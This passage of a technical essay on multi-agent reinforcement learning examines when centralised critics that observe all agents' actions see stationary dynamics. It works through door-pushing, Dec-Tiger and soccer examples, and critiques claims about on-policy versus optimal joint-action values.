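A recent experiment in a similar setting had a different result. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared independent with centralised Q-learning in a predator–prey grid where agents differ in speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse, even though the agents could observe everything and their values were stored in an exact table. Fixed dynamics evidently don't guarantee better learning, even without the approximation error a neural network would introduce.

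*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* comes closer to the identity itself. Laurent and colleagues prove that history matters for learners that do not communicate, and remark that the process stays Markovian for an agent that observes the others' actions. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learner had already used this idea in 1998, in games with a single state. By 2019, critics that observe the global state and all actions had become a standard category of method, which Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad present in *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a strategy against non-stationarity.

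### What the argument assumes

The proof relies only on the definition of a Markov game. A real system may not fit that definition, and each departure from it reintroduces some non-stationarity.

Observing every agent's actions makes the dynamics fixed only if the game's own rules are fixed. Suppose a joint push opens the door with probability 0.9 when the hinge is new, but 0.6 a year later because the hinge has worn. The partner did not cause this drift, so recording its actions won't remove it. In principle, adding the wear to the state would, just as adding the date did for the door that changed from day to day. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) points out that any source of non-stationarity can go into the unobserved part of the state. But this doesn't help a learner that can't measure the wear.

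The state description therefore has to be complete. An incomplete one can add noise and also make the outcome probabilities depend on the partner's policy. Suppose joint pushes fail one time in ten because a latch sticks at random, and the state leaves out the latch. As long as the partner pushes without regard to the latch, joint pushes succeed 90% of the time. Then the partner, which has a microphone, learns to recognise the sound of a stuck latch and not to push when it hears one. Joint pushes now succeed every time. The learner has recorded both actions correctly and the door works as before, but the probability that a joint push succeeds has risen from 0.9 to 1 because the partner's policy changed.

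Correlation was harmless in the lamp example because the lamp had no bearing on whether the door would open, but the latch decides whether it opens. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formal condition that rules out cases like the latch. The next state must be a fixed function of the current state, the action and random noise that is independent of the action. The latch breaks this condition because it is noise that the partner can hear and act on. Adding the latch to the state makes the identity hold again. If nobody can observe the full state, the learner needs a substitute, such as the agents' joint history.

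The argument also requires the learner to observe the actions of every agent that affects the outcome. Suppose a cleaning robot from another company, whose actions the learner doesn't observe, sometimes blocks the far side of the door just as the other two push. If it blocks 10% of joint pushes, they succeed 81% of the time. If it learns to spend more time in that corridor and blocks half of the joint pushes, they succeed 45% of the time. The learner averages over the cleaning robot's behavior, just as an independent learner averages over its partner's.

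A related difficulty arises when a team's membership changes. A transition function that takes only two agents' actions as input cannot account for a third robot's push. The designers can list every agent that might ever take part, record in the state which ones are present, and give absent agents a single action that does nothing. This covers only the arrivals and departures they foresaw, so it leaves out a cleaning robot they did not expect.

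For the dynamics to look fixed, the joint action has to include all of each agent's actions, including messages, which are easy to leave out because they don't look like actions. Suppose the state includes a "ready" light that each robot can switch on in the other by radio, but the log records only movements. As the robots learn to use the signal, the light comes on more often after the same movements, so the dynamics appear to drift.

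Errors in the recorded actions have a milder effect. Berenji and Vengerov, in *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that adding information about other agents to the state is hard in noisy environments, where an agent can't reliably tell what the others are doing. Suppose agent 1's camera misreads the partner's action one time in ten. In the early period, with q = 0.2, the door opens on 65% of apparent joint pushes, because only 69% of them are real. In the late period, with q = 0.9, it opens on 89%, because nearly 99% are real. The drift from 0.65 to 0.89 is less than half the drift from 0.26 to 0.82 that agent 1 would see without a camera, so imperfect observation still helps. In a simulator the objection mostly doesn't apply, because the program can log the agents' actions exactly. Lowe and colleagues make a similar point in defence of their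 own method, which also uses the other agents' observations and policies.

A correct record of every agent's actions can still omit timing that affects the outcome. Suppose the partner leans on the door instead of pushing, and a lean takes three steps but applies force only on the third. If agent 1 pushes at a random step of the lean, the door opens with probability (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.37. If the partner learns to start leaning two steps before agent 1 pushes, so that both apply force together, the probability is 0.9. The log contains "push" and "lean" in both cases. It also needs to include how long the partner has been leaning, most naturally as part of the state.

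The proof also assumes that policies affect the environment only through actions. Software can violate this assumption through side effects. A larger neural network may take longer to compute its choice and so delay the push, or it may drain the battery faster. The door may also have an access system that admits only robots with certified software, so that every policy update locks the robot out until someone renews the certificate. The same joint push then has different results before and after the update. Agents that base their behaviour on one another's policies, the subject of *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), don't violate the assumption, because a partner that reads agent 1's program and decides to push still affects the door by pushing.

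The identity covers only next states, so rewards need a separate assumption. If agent i's reward depends only on the state and the joint action, the policies cancel from its expected value just as they did from T. The expectation must be conditioned on the whole joint action because the reward can depend on other agents' actions. Lowe and colleagues define an agent's reward as a function of the state and that agent's own action, but their example of noisy policy gradients is a game that gives a reward only when all agents choose the same action. In that game, an agent that knows only its own action can't tell what reward to expect.

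The premise is false when the reward is itself learned. Suppose a model trained on human ratings scores each attempt at the door and gives a forceful joint push 0.8. The raters complain about the banging, the developers retrain the model, and the same push now scores 0.3. The transition probabilities haven't changed, so what the learner knows about how doors open is still correct, but its estimates of the actions' values are out of date. If the developers have kept the old transitions, they can rescore them with the new model before reusing them.

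### Actions that come too late to act on

In a Markov game, all agents act at the same time. When agent 1 decides whether to push, its partner has not yet acted, so agent 1 cannot observe the partner's action for that step. It can apply the identity only after the step, once it has observed that action.

To see what this costs, suppose again that an open door is worth 1 and a push costs 0.4 in effort. For a single attempt, agent 1's expected rewards are:

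| | Partner pushes | Partner doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 pushes | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Agent 1 doesn't push | 0.1 | 0.1 |

These four numbers never change, and a learner that records both actions can estimate them from data of any age. But agent 1 has to choose its action before it knows its partner's. Pushing is worth 0.8q − 0.3 on average and not pushing is worth 0.1, so agent 1 should push only if q is above 0.5. Like Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, it still has to predict the partner's behaviour, and the prediction can go out of date.

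If the agents take turns, the difficulty goes away, because the first agent's move is part of the state by the time the second one chooses. Tan suggested, as a question for later work, that hunters might tell each other what they intend to do, to avoid collisions. An announcement works like an early move if the agent always does what it announced. Otherwise it is just another observation, and its meaning can change as the partner learns when to act as announced.

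Training doesn't face this limit, because it uses records of finished steps, which include every agent's action. A critic can therefore take the joint action as input, though its values may still change with the policies. Lowe and colleagues build on actor-critic methods because, in Q-learning, the function that learns the values also picks the actions, so it generally can't use information during training that will be missing when the agent acts.

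## What has to be observed when the state is hidden

The dynamics are fixed given the state and all agents' actions, but no agent sees the state in a Dec-POMDP. A learner has to use all agents' current observations, one agent's own history, or the joint history instead. A critic trained in a simulator can also use the true state, because the simulator can supply it.

### A switch that only one agent knows about

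Suppose agent 2 begins each episode alone in a control room, where it turns a switch on with probability q and otherwise leaves it off. Both agents then stand at a door with a blank screen and choose "go", whatever happened in the control room. The door opens only if the switch is on.

A learner that records both agents' current observations and actions stores the entry "blank, blank, go, go". The door opens after this entry with probability q, so the success rate changes whenever agent 2 changes how often it uses the switch. Even with q unchanged, the door would open every time this entry appeared if agent 2 learned to choose "go" only after turning the switch on.

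The drift disappears once the record includes agent 2's action in the control room. If q is 0.2 early in training and 0.9 later, the door opens with these probabilities when both agents choose "go":

| What the learner knows besides the two "go" actions | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Both current observations | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1's own history | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Joint history in which agent 2 turned the switch on | 1 | 1 |
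| Joint history in which agent 2 left it off | 0 | 0 |
| True state, switch on | 1 | 1 |
| True state, switch off | 0 | 0 |

(Agent 2's own history would also work here, but only because agent 2 is the one who touched the switch.)

Current observations are enough if together they reveal the state, as they would if the screen displayed the switch's setting. Otherwise they may not be enough. Amato notes that Lowe and colleagues allow their critic's input to consist of all agents' current observations, but argues that the input should contain the agents' histories.

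### Why the policies cancel from the joint history

The joint history worked in the switch example because it happened to contain the one action that mattered. In fact it always works. Let b₀(s₀) be the probability that an episode starts in state s₀, and let O(o | a, s′) be the probability that the agents receive joint observation o after joint action a leads to state s′. Write hₖ for the joint history at step k, and π(aₖ | hₖ) for the product of the agents' probabilities of choosing their parts of aₖ, each given its own history. The probability of a whole sequence of states together with a joint history is then

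P(s₀, …, sₜ, hₜ) = b₀(s₀) × Π π(aₖ | hₖ) T(sₖ, aₖ, sₖ₊₁) O(oₖ₊₁ | aₖ, sₖ₊₁)

where the product runs over the steps k from 0 to t − 1. To get the probability of the current state together with the history, add this up over all sequences of earlier states. The policy terms contain only recorded actions and observations, so they are the same for every sequence in the sum and can move outside it:

P(sₜ, hₜ) = [ Π π(aₖ | hₖ) ] × W(sₜ, hₜ)

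Here W is the sum of the remaining terms, all of which belong to the environment. Dividing by the total over all possible current states removes the bracket:

P(sₜ | hₜ) = W(sₜ, hₜ) / Σ W(s′, hₜ)

So the probability of each hidden state given the joint history doesn't depend on how the agents choose their actions. When Amato writes the value of a joint policy in a Dec-POMDP, the corresponding term includes the joint history and the starting distribution but no policies. The probabilities of the next joint observation follow directly:

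P(o | h, a) = Σ P(s | h) T(s, a, s′) O(o | a, s′)

with the sum over both s and s′. Nothing on the right changes when the agents learn. The expected reward is fixed for the same reason. As with the earlier identity, this holds only for histories that have some chance of occurring.

The policy terms cancel only if each agent acts solely on information in the record. The earlier argument failed when the partner listened for a stuck latch, because the sound was not in the learner's log. If the joint history includes what the partner's microphone picked up, the terms cancel again.

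The history must also include actions. Amato mentions that many researchers keep only observations, which is enough for deterministic policies because an agent can reconstruct its past actions from its observations. This doesn't work for a critic that is still used after the policy changes. In the switch example, agent 2 might always turn the switch on this month and always leave it off next month. Its observations would be the same in both months, but the door would stop opening.

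The number of possible joint histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two agents, two actions and two observations each, each step has 16 possible outcomes, so five steps produce more than a million joint histories. A learner will see few of them often enough to average over, and in practice a neural network has to compress them. If the compressed history omits agent 2's visit to the control room, the drift comes back.

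### Why one agent's history is not enough

Suppose the learner has only agent 1's history, h₁. It then has to add up over everything agent 2 might have seen and done:

P(s, h₁) = [ Π π₁ ] × Σ [ Π π₂ ] W(s, h₁, h₂)

The sum is over agent 2's possible histories h₂. Agent 1's policy terms still factor out of the sum and cancel, which is why a single agent in a POMDP can change its own policy without changing what its history implies about the state. Agent 2's policy terms vary with h₂, so they stay inside the sum as weights. The averaging formula for independent learners has the same form, but it averages over agent 2's unobserved actions instead of its unobserved histories.

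As a result, the same observation can become stronger or weaker evidence about the hidden state. Suppose agent 1 has a gauge that reports the switch's setting correctly 80% of the time. When q is 0.2, a reading of "on" is right only half the time, because the switch is usually off and false "on" readings are as common as true ones. When q is 0.9, the same reading is right 97% of the time. Agent 1 has to relearn how much to trust the reading, even though the gauge's accuracy hasn't changed.

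### What the true state leaves out

Given the true state and the joint action, the dynamics are fixed, and the state is usually far more compact than a joint history. State-based critics have therefore become common in multi-agent learning.

A critic estimates on-policy values, which depend on what the agents will do next as well as on how the environment will respond. Two teams in the same state may know different things and so behave differently, but a state-based critic has to give both the same value.

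*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) analyses this problem for a single agent. It first shows that the value of a state may not be well defined. Computing that value requires the probability of each action in the state, which depends on the probability of each history given the state, and this generally changes with time. For example, an agent that always looks around for two steps before acting can behave differently in the same state depending on the time step. Giving the critic the time step makes the values well defined but harder to learn.

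*A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for teams, state-based critics can bias the policy gradient. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis with a definition of state value that always exists, though the value can still be wrong. It averages over all the histories that pass through a state, giving more weight to those that occur often and, if there is discounting, early.

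### Two states and many histories: Dec-Tiger

Their main example is Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem from 2003. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one of them, equally likely to be either. At each step an agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, but doesn't learn what its partner heard. In the version Lyu and colleagues use, opening any door ends the episode. The team's rewards are:

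| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Listening helps if the agents use what they hear well. Without it, the best they can do is agree on a door in advance, which earns −15 on average. Suppose instead that they both listen twice. Each then opens a door only if it heard the tiger on the same side both times, and otherwise listens once more. This strategy earns about 5.2 over three steps.

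Lyu and colleagues work through a cruder policy, in which each agent listens twice and then opens the door more likely to be safe, choosing at random if it heard one sound from each side. Each agent picks the safe door 85% of the time. Both are right with probability 0.7225, both are wrong with probability 0.0225, and they choose different doors with probability 0.255, so the expected reward for the final step is −12.175. The two listens add a total reward of −4, so the undiscounted value at the start is −16.175.

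Now compute the value of listening as a function of state alone. The tiger doesn't move, so the state after a listen is the same as before. In that state, both agents listen on two steps out of three and open doors on the third, so the value Q of a joint listen satisfies

Q = −2 + (2/3) Q + (1/3)(−12.175)

which gives Q = −18.175. This is 2 too low at the start of the game. The state doesn't show how often the agents have already listened, so the calculation allows for three listens on average, counting the present one, when only two will take place.

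The error grows as the agents learn more about where the tiger is. Suppose both have heard it on the left twice, so that it is there with probability 0.999. If they listened once more, they would open the right-hand door next, whatever they heard, and the total expected reward would be 17.93. (Lyu and colleagues report 19.93, which omits the penalty for the extra listen.) The state-based value is still −18.175 for both states, so no weighted average of the two can equal 17.93.

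The effect on training is clearest in the actor-critic update, which scores each step by r + γV(s′) − V(s). Under this policy V is −16.175 for both states. A listen leaves the state unchanged, so without discounting it always scores −2, however informative the sounds were. Opening the safe door together scores 20 + 16.175, or about 36, so the opening gets all the credit even though the listening made it possible. A correct history-based critic would score these listens at zero on average, because its value for each history already includes the penalties for the listens still to come. But its score for the second listen would depend on the sounds, and would be about 19 if all four agreed.

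Amato concludes that agents with a state-based critic would learn to open a door without listening. But the bias doesn't always make opening a door look better than listening. At the start of the game, an agent that opens a door while its partner listens can expect −46, so listening still scores better under either critic. A correct critic doesn't guarantee success either, since agents with a joint-history critic in Lyu and colleagues' experiments also gave up listening and opened an agreed door on the first step.

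### The proof that the gradient can be biased

The general proof needs only two joint histories that imply the same probabilities for the hidden state but lead the agents to behave differently. The average of the state values, weighted by those probabilities, is the same for both histories. The histories' true values usually differ, and when they do, the average is wrong for at least one of them.

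Dec-Tiger has several such histories under the policy above. All three of these leave the tiger equally likely to be behind either door:

- At the start, before anyone has listened, the true value is −16.175.
- If each agent has heard one sound from each side, both open doors at random and the value is −57.5.
- If one agent has heard the tiger twice on the left and the other has heard it twice on the right, they are certain to open different doors and the value is −100.

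A state-based critic gives −16.175 in every case.

Biased values can bias the gradient, even though errors might cancel when the gradient averages over many situations. Lyu and colleagues show this with a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for each pair of history and action. Each pair's value affects only that pair's entry in the gradient, so errors in other pairs' values can't offset an error in that one.

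Their numerical example about opening a door contains an arithmetic slip. Opening a door ends the game, so both critics give it the same value, the expected reward. The first listen is a sound example. Its gradient entry is proportional to −18.175 with the state-based critic and to −16.175 with the history-based one, while the entries for opening a door are the same with both.

### Giving the critic the history as well

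The remedy that Baisero and Amato propose, and that Lyu and colleagues recommend for teams, is to give the critic both the history and the state. The history determines how the agents will behave and the state determines how the environment will. For a joint history h, the resulting values average out correctly:

Q(h, a) = Σ P(s | h) Q(h, s, a)

A state-based critic replaces Q(h, s, a) with Q(s, a), which averages over all the histories h that reach state s, including those that didn't happen in this episode. A critic that takes both h and s avoids this averaging, so its expected policy gradient is the same as that of a history-based critic.

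Giving the critic the state as well as the joint history does add noise. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a barista who doesn't know whether a customer wants tea or coffee, and who gets a reward of 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. If both preferences are equally likely, the value of serving tea given what the barista knows is 0. Given the state, which includes the customer's preference, the value is 1 or −1, with a variance of 1. The average is still correct, but each update depends on a fact that the barista couldn't have used. They prove that if both critics are exact, the gradient from a critic with both inputs varies at least as much as the gradient from one with the joint history alone.

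Baisero and Amato suggest that adding the state makes the critic easier to train, even when the history already contains all the information the gradient needs. A network that receives only a long history must learn what that history implies about the world, and the true state makes this easier. They conjecture that any state drawn at random from the distribution P(s | h) would work equally well.

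Their experiments support the combination, at least for single agents. They compared critics on eight navigation tasks in which the agent must gather and remember information, with 20 runs for each setting. The state-based critic was competitive on only one task. On four it failed completely, on two it settled slowly on a poor policy, and on the last its performance collapsed during training. The critic with both inputs matched or beat the alternatives on all eight. It was the only one to solve either version of Heaven-Hell, in which the agent must first visit a priest to find out which branch of a fork leads to heaven. The state includes the positions of the agent and heaven, but not whether the agent has visited the priest.

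The results for teams are more mixed. Lyu and colleagues found that the methods performed similarly on most tasks, with 20 runs per method. Critics with both inputs usually did better on the more complicated or less observable tasks, and had a clear advantage late in training on a predator–prey task. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend them as the default when the nature of a task is unclear. However, the state-based critic did best in a box-pushing task, where the team could push a heavy box to a nearby target for a reward of 10 or to a distant one for 100. Only the state-based critic led the team to the distant target. A biased gradient can push agents out of a poor solution by accident, although there is no reason to rely on this.

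### Why many benchmarks hide the bias

The bias depends on how much the agents' behaviour varies between histories that reach the same state. In many popular tasks, it varies little. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used set of combat scenarios, each agent sees all units within a certain range, and Lyu and colleagues found that units further away seldom affect what the agent should do. State-based critics performed best in most of the scenarios tested.

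Memory may also be of no use in a task where part of the state is hidden. In one common test, two agents that can't see each other try to meet on a grid. They can go to an agreed spot and wait, so remembering past observations gains them nothing. Baisero and Amato make a similar criticism of earlier robot experiments with state-based critics, in which every camera image showed the whole workspace without obstructions, so the robot could in effect see the state.

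Good results on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that a state-based critic will work where agents must search, ask or listen. A useful check is to train agents that respond only to their latest observation. If they do nearly as well as agents with memory, the task probably can't reveal the bias. The critic may still be biased on that task, because Baisero and Amato prove that even for agents without memory, state values are generally biased unless observations and states correspond one to one.

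### Using the agent's own memory

A critic that takes both the history and the state as input normally needs its own recurrent network to keep a running summary of the history. The agent's policy already has such a network. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove that the critic can use the policy's summary, or memory, together with the state and still give an unbiased gradient.

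The proof follows one step of play. The agent's action depends on the past only through its memory, and the next state depends on the current state and the action. The next observation depends on the next state, and the next memory depends on the old memory, the action and the new observation. So the state and the memory together determine the probabilities of everything that follows, even if the memory omits most of the history. The memory alone is not enough, because the same memory can occur in different states.

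Louette and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that had ten seconds to catch another, either in an open arena or in one with a wall that could hide the target. They used 20 training runs per critic. The memory-based critic learned faster than one with a separate history network in both arenas. A critic given only the state did as well in the open arena and only slightly worse in the one with the wall, so bias made little difference here.

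A critic that received the state, the current observation and the previous action failed to learn in either arena. Louette and colleagues take this as confirmation that memory matters, but the state-only critic learned well with even less information. It seems more likely that the critic failed because the extra inputs made it harder to train.

The target drone followed one of four fixed behaviours, and the state given to the critic identified which. Louette and colleagues leave opponents that learn or have memories of their own to future work. By the same reasoning, the critic for a team of such agents would need every agent's memory. The probabilities of moving from one memory to the next also change during training, because each update changes how the network summarises events, and the same events then leave a different memory. A joint history only records what happened, so its transition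 probabilities stay the same however much the agents learn.

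## Fixed dynamics, changing values

A learner that records the state and every agent's action can estimate the transition function from old data as well as new. But agents choose actions by the reward they expect, which also depends on what all the agents do later.

### A door that needs two pushes

This version of the door example has a second step. At the first step, the door opens with probability 0.9 if both agents push and 0.1 otherwise, as before. If it stays shut, the episode ends with no reward. If it opens, the team gets through and earns 1 if both agents push again, and earns nothing otherwise. Pushing carries no penalty this time, and there is no discounting. Agent 1 always pushes, and its partner pushes with probability q at each step.

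Suppose both agents push at the first step. The door opens with probability 0.9, and the partner then pushes again with probability q, so the on-policy value of the joint push is 0.9q. This value rises from 0.18 in the early period, when q = 0.2, to 0.81 in the late period, when q = 0.9, even though the state, the joint action and the door's opening probability are the same.

The optimal team value of the joint push is its value if both agents act optimally afterwards, which means pushing again. This value is 0.9 in both periods because it doesn't depend on q.

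Now let agent 1 leave at the start and collect a sure 0.3 instead. It has to decide before it sees its partner's move, so pushing is worth

(0.1 + 0.8q) × q

where the first factor is the chance that the door opens and the second is the chance that the partner pushes again. This comes to 0.052 in the early period and 0.738 in the late one. Agent 1 should leave early in training and push later on, and the switch comes when q passes about 0.55.

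| | Early (q = 0.2) | Late (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the door opens if both push | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| On-policy value of both pushing | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Optimal team value of both pushing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1's best response at the start | Leave | Push |

Researchers call both values in the middle rows "the Q-value of the joint action", which makes it easy to prove something about one and then assume it holds for the other.

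### Where the policies come back in

The on-policy value of a joint action a to agent i satisfies

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Σ π(a′ | s′) Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The first sum is over next states, and the second is over the joint actions the agents might take there. Rᵢ and T don't depend on any agent's policy, but π is the joint policy of all the agents. Once a is known, the value no longer depends on the policies at the current step, but it still depends on them at later steps because those actions haven't happened yet.

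If there are no later steps, the joint-action value is the expected reward, which stays fixed. This is why the joint values in Claus and Boutilier's one-round matching game never changed. In a Markov game, the agents' strategies also affect future rewards. The agents play a "stage game" in each state, and its payoffs include those future rewards, so the payoffs may change as the agents change their strategies. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) gives this as the reason that convergence results for repeated play of one game don't carry over to Markov games.

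The more steps depend on the partner, the more the value can change. If the agents had to push ten more times after the door opened, the value of the joint push would be 0.9q¹⁰. If q then fell from 0.95 to 0.90, that value would fall from 0.54 to 0.31.

This also limits what a learner can do with old data. Suppose agent 1 stores the total reward that followed each joint push, and its buffer holds equal numbers from the early and late periods. The average is 0.495, which is wrong for both periods. If it stores single transitions instead, the old ones are still good samples of how the door behaves. It can combine them with an up-to-date estimate of what an open door is worth, now 0.9, and get the correct value of 0.81. But that estimate depends on the partner's current policy, so the critic update used by Lowe and colleagues needs the other agents' policies as well as their recorded actions.

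### The same problem with a single agent

Suppose one controller operates both robots, and at each step it makes the second one push with probability q. The joint push is still worth 0.9q, which still rises as the controller learns, although this is now an ordinary MDP with one learner. Every actor-critic method has this problem of values changing as its policy changes.

Convergence proofs usually deal with this by letting the actor learn so slowly that the critic is always nearly up to date. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) likewise assume critics that have converged for the current policies, which they admit is unrealistic. In practice, they say, each policy update leaves the critic partly out of date and biased towards the rewards that earlier policies earned. A critic that learns from its own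 estimates of later states then spreads the error. They state that this non-stationarity affects centralised and decentralised critics alike, since both estimate on-policy values.

Lyu and colleagues still expect a centralised critic to cope better, and the door example shows why it might. A decentralised critic that sees only agent 1's push has to track (0.1 + 0.8q)q, which grows fourteenfold between the two periods, while a centralised critic has to track 0.9q, which grows four and a half times. Observing the partner's first push removes one of the two factors that depend on q. Lyu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the centralised critic's learning targets having no variance. That is true of a one-round game with fixed rewards, but not in general. In the two-step door example, the targets still vary with whether the door opens and whether the partner pushes again.

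The multi-agent case differs from the single-agent case more in control than in information. A single learner can slow its own actor, and a designer who trains a whole team can slow all of the actors, but an agent can't slow opponents that belong to someone else. A single agent's updates are also meant to raise its own expected reward, whereas another agent's updates may lower it. If the partner at the door has its own reward function and learns that it can get more reward elsewhere, q falls and agent 1's values fall with it, however well agent 1 is learning.

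### Claims that go too far

The identity of Lowe and colleagues concerns the probabilities of next states. Some later writers have stretched it to cover values.

In *Policy Distillation and Value Matching in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Wadhwania, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out that with a decentralised critic, the value of the same observation and action may differ between two times, because the other agents may have acted differently. With a centralised critic, they say, the joint value is equal at any two times if all observations and actions are equal, a condition that "is satisfied at all points in time". If these are on-policy values, the two-step door is a counterexample, because the joint push is worth 0.18 at one time and 0.81 at another.

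The claim is right if it refers to optimal values. The agents share a team reward, so if their combined observations reveal the state, each joint action has an optimal team value that never changes. The equation also holds for on-policy values if no agent's policy changes between the two times. But the critics in the paper's methods evaluate the current policies, which do change.

Wadhwania and colleagues' own method uses distillation to merge what several agents have learned into a single new policy. They warn that learning may then diverge if the critic isn't updated, because it no longer matches the new policy, and much of their paper is about how to update it. If joint values were the same at all times, a critic that had learned them correctly would not need this update.

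The survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) describes the method of Lowe and colleagues in similar terms. Because training takes account of everyone's observations and actions, "each agent perceives the environment as stationary". This is correct if "environment" means the transition and reward functions, if the observations reveal the state, and if "perceives" refers to the critic during training, since the trained agent sees only its own observations. Two paragraphs earlier, Papoudakis and colleagues write more carefully that agents with this information don't experience unexpected changes in the dynamics.

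Observing actions does not remove the non-stationarity in their introductory example, in which two players repeat rock-paper-scissors. One comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first one responds, and so on. A player who records both moves soon knows the payoff of every pair of moves. Those payoffs never change, and there is no later step to make the values drift. But the best response still changes whenever the opponent's habits do, so the cycle can continue.

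Baumann (2022) writes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that a centralised action-value function takes in the actions of all agents "and is therefore stationary". But the function has a superscript for the agents' current policies, which shows that its value still depends on them. The statement would be true of an optimal team value, or of policies that had stopped changing.

These claims are single sentences in works about other topics, and none of the three works depends on them. But a reader who believes them will expect a centralised critic to have a fixed target, and may misdiagnose unstable training. Lyu and colleagues mention "stationary learning targets" as part of the usual intuition in favour of centralised critics, and add that nobody had proved or tested such intuitions.

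### Values that are fixed by definition

A joint-action value can be fixed if its definition doesn't refer to what the other agents actually do next. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, set out the options in a convenient way. Let agent i learn values for joint actions with the update

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ]

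Even when Q includes the whole joint action, we still have to choose what to use for Vᵢ(s′), the value of the next state. Each choice is an assumption about how all the agents will play from then on.

**Full cooperation.** If all agents share one reward, the learner can set V(s′) to the highest Q-value of any joint action in s′. This is ordinary Q-learning with joint actions in place of single-agent actions. If the learner sees the full state and the agents keep trying every joint action in every state, Watkins and Dayan's guarantee applies, and the values converge to the optimal team values whatever policies produced the data. At the open door, the highest value is 1, so the first joint push is worth 0.9 even if the partner hardly ever pushes.

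The team could earn 0.9, but if agent 1 acts on that value in the early period, it will push and earn 0.052 on average, when it could have had 0.3. The maximum suits a team whose members will all end up acting on the same values, though they may still need a way to break ties. In the matching game, both matching pairs are worth 10, so neither agent can work out from the values alone which pair to aim for.

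**Direct opposition.** In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. For this case Littman proposed minimax-Q, in which the next state is worth the most that the agent can guarantee itself against the worst possible opponent:

V(s) = max min Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

The sum is over the agent's own actions a, the minimum is over the opponent's actions o, and the maximum is over the agent's possible policies π in that state, including random ones. The agent finds the best π by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. In rock-paper-scissors, the best π plays each move with probability 1/3, which guarantees an average payoff of 0.

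This definition does not depend on the actual opponent's policy. The value is still 0 against an opponent who always plays rock, even though playing paper would win every time. According to Shoham and colleagues, Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 1996 that minimax-Q converges to the correct values in any zero-sum game, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates.

Littman tested the algorithm on a simple version of soccer. Two players move on a grid of four rows and five columns, and a player who tries to enter the other's square loses the ball. A predictable attacker can therefore be blocked for ever. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignored the opponent's actions. In each pair, one policy trained against random moves and the other against a second learner of the same kind. After a million steps, Littman froze the policies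 and had them play a random opponent, a hand-built one, and a challenger trained by Q-learning specifically to beat them. They won the following shares of completed games:

| Learner, and its opponent in training | Against random moves | Against hand-built policy | Against trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random moves | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
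| Q-learning, random moves | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

If their values had fully converged, the two minimax-Q policies should have done equally well, and neither should have lost more than half its games to any challenger. Littman concluded that a million steps had not been enough for convergence. The Q-learning policies' results against the hand-built player were largely luck, and neither policy ever scored against its challenger. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of observing the opponent's actions, because minimax-Q also differs from Q-learning in allowing random policies. Littman attributes much of the Q-learners' failure to their deterministic policies.

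Learning to play safely can also make an agent slower to exploit a weak opponent. In 100,000 steps against an opponent that moved at random, the Q-learner that had trained against that opponent finished 11,300 games and won nearly all of them. The minimax-Q learner with the same training finished 6,500, because it had learned to play against an ideal opponent.

Most games are neither fully cooperative nor fully opposed. For these games, *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) takes the value of the next state from a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. At each update, the learner treats the current Q-values in the next state as the payoffs of a one-round game, finds an equilibrium of that game, and uses its own payoff at that equilibrium as Vᵢ(s′). The learner needs Q-values for every agent, so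 it must observe the other agents' rewards as well as their actions.

A game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. The open door has two that involve no randomness. In the first, both agents push and earn 1, and neither gains by stopping. In the second, neither pushes and they earn 0, and neither can do better alone because a single push achieves nothing. The value of the first joint push is therefore not fixed until an equilibrium is selected, since it is 0.9 under the first and 0 under the second.

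The convergence proof avoids this difficulty by restricting the games. According to Shoham and colleagues, it covers only games in which some joint action gives every agent its highest possible payoff, and games with a saddle point, an equilibrium at which no agent loses if the others deviate. This condition must hold for the games that the Q-values define at every stage of learning, including early on, when the values are mostly wrong. Shoham and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely in practice and hard to check in advance. They add that natural examples are hard to find beyond the zero-sum and fully cooperative games that earlier methods already covered.

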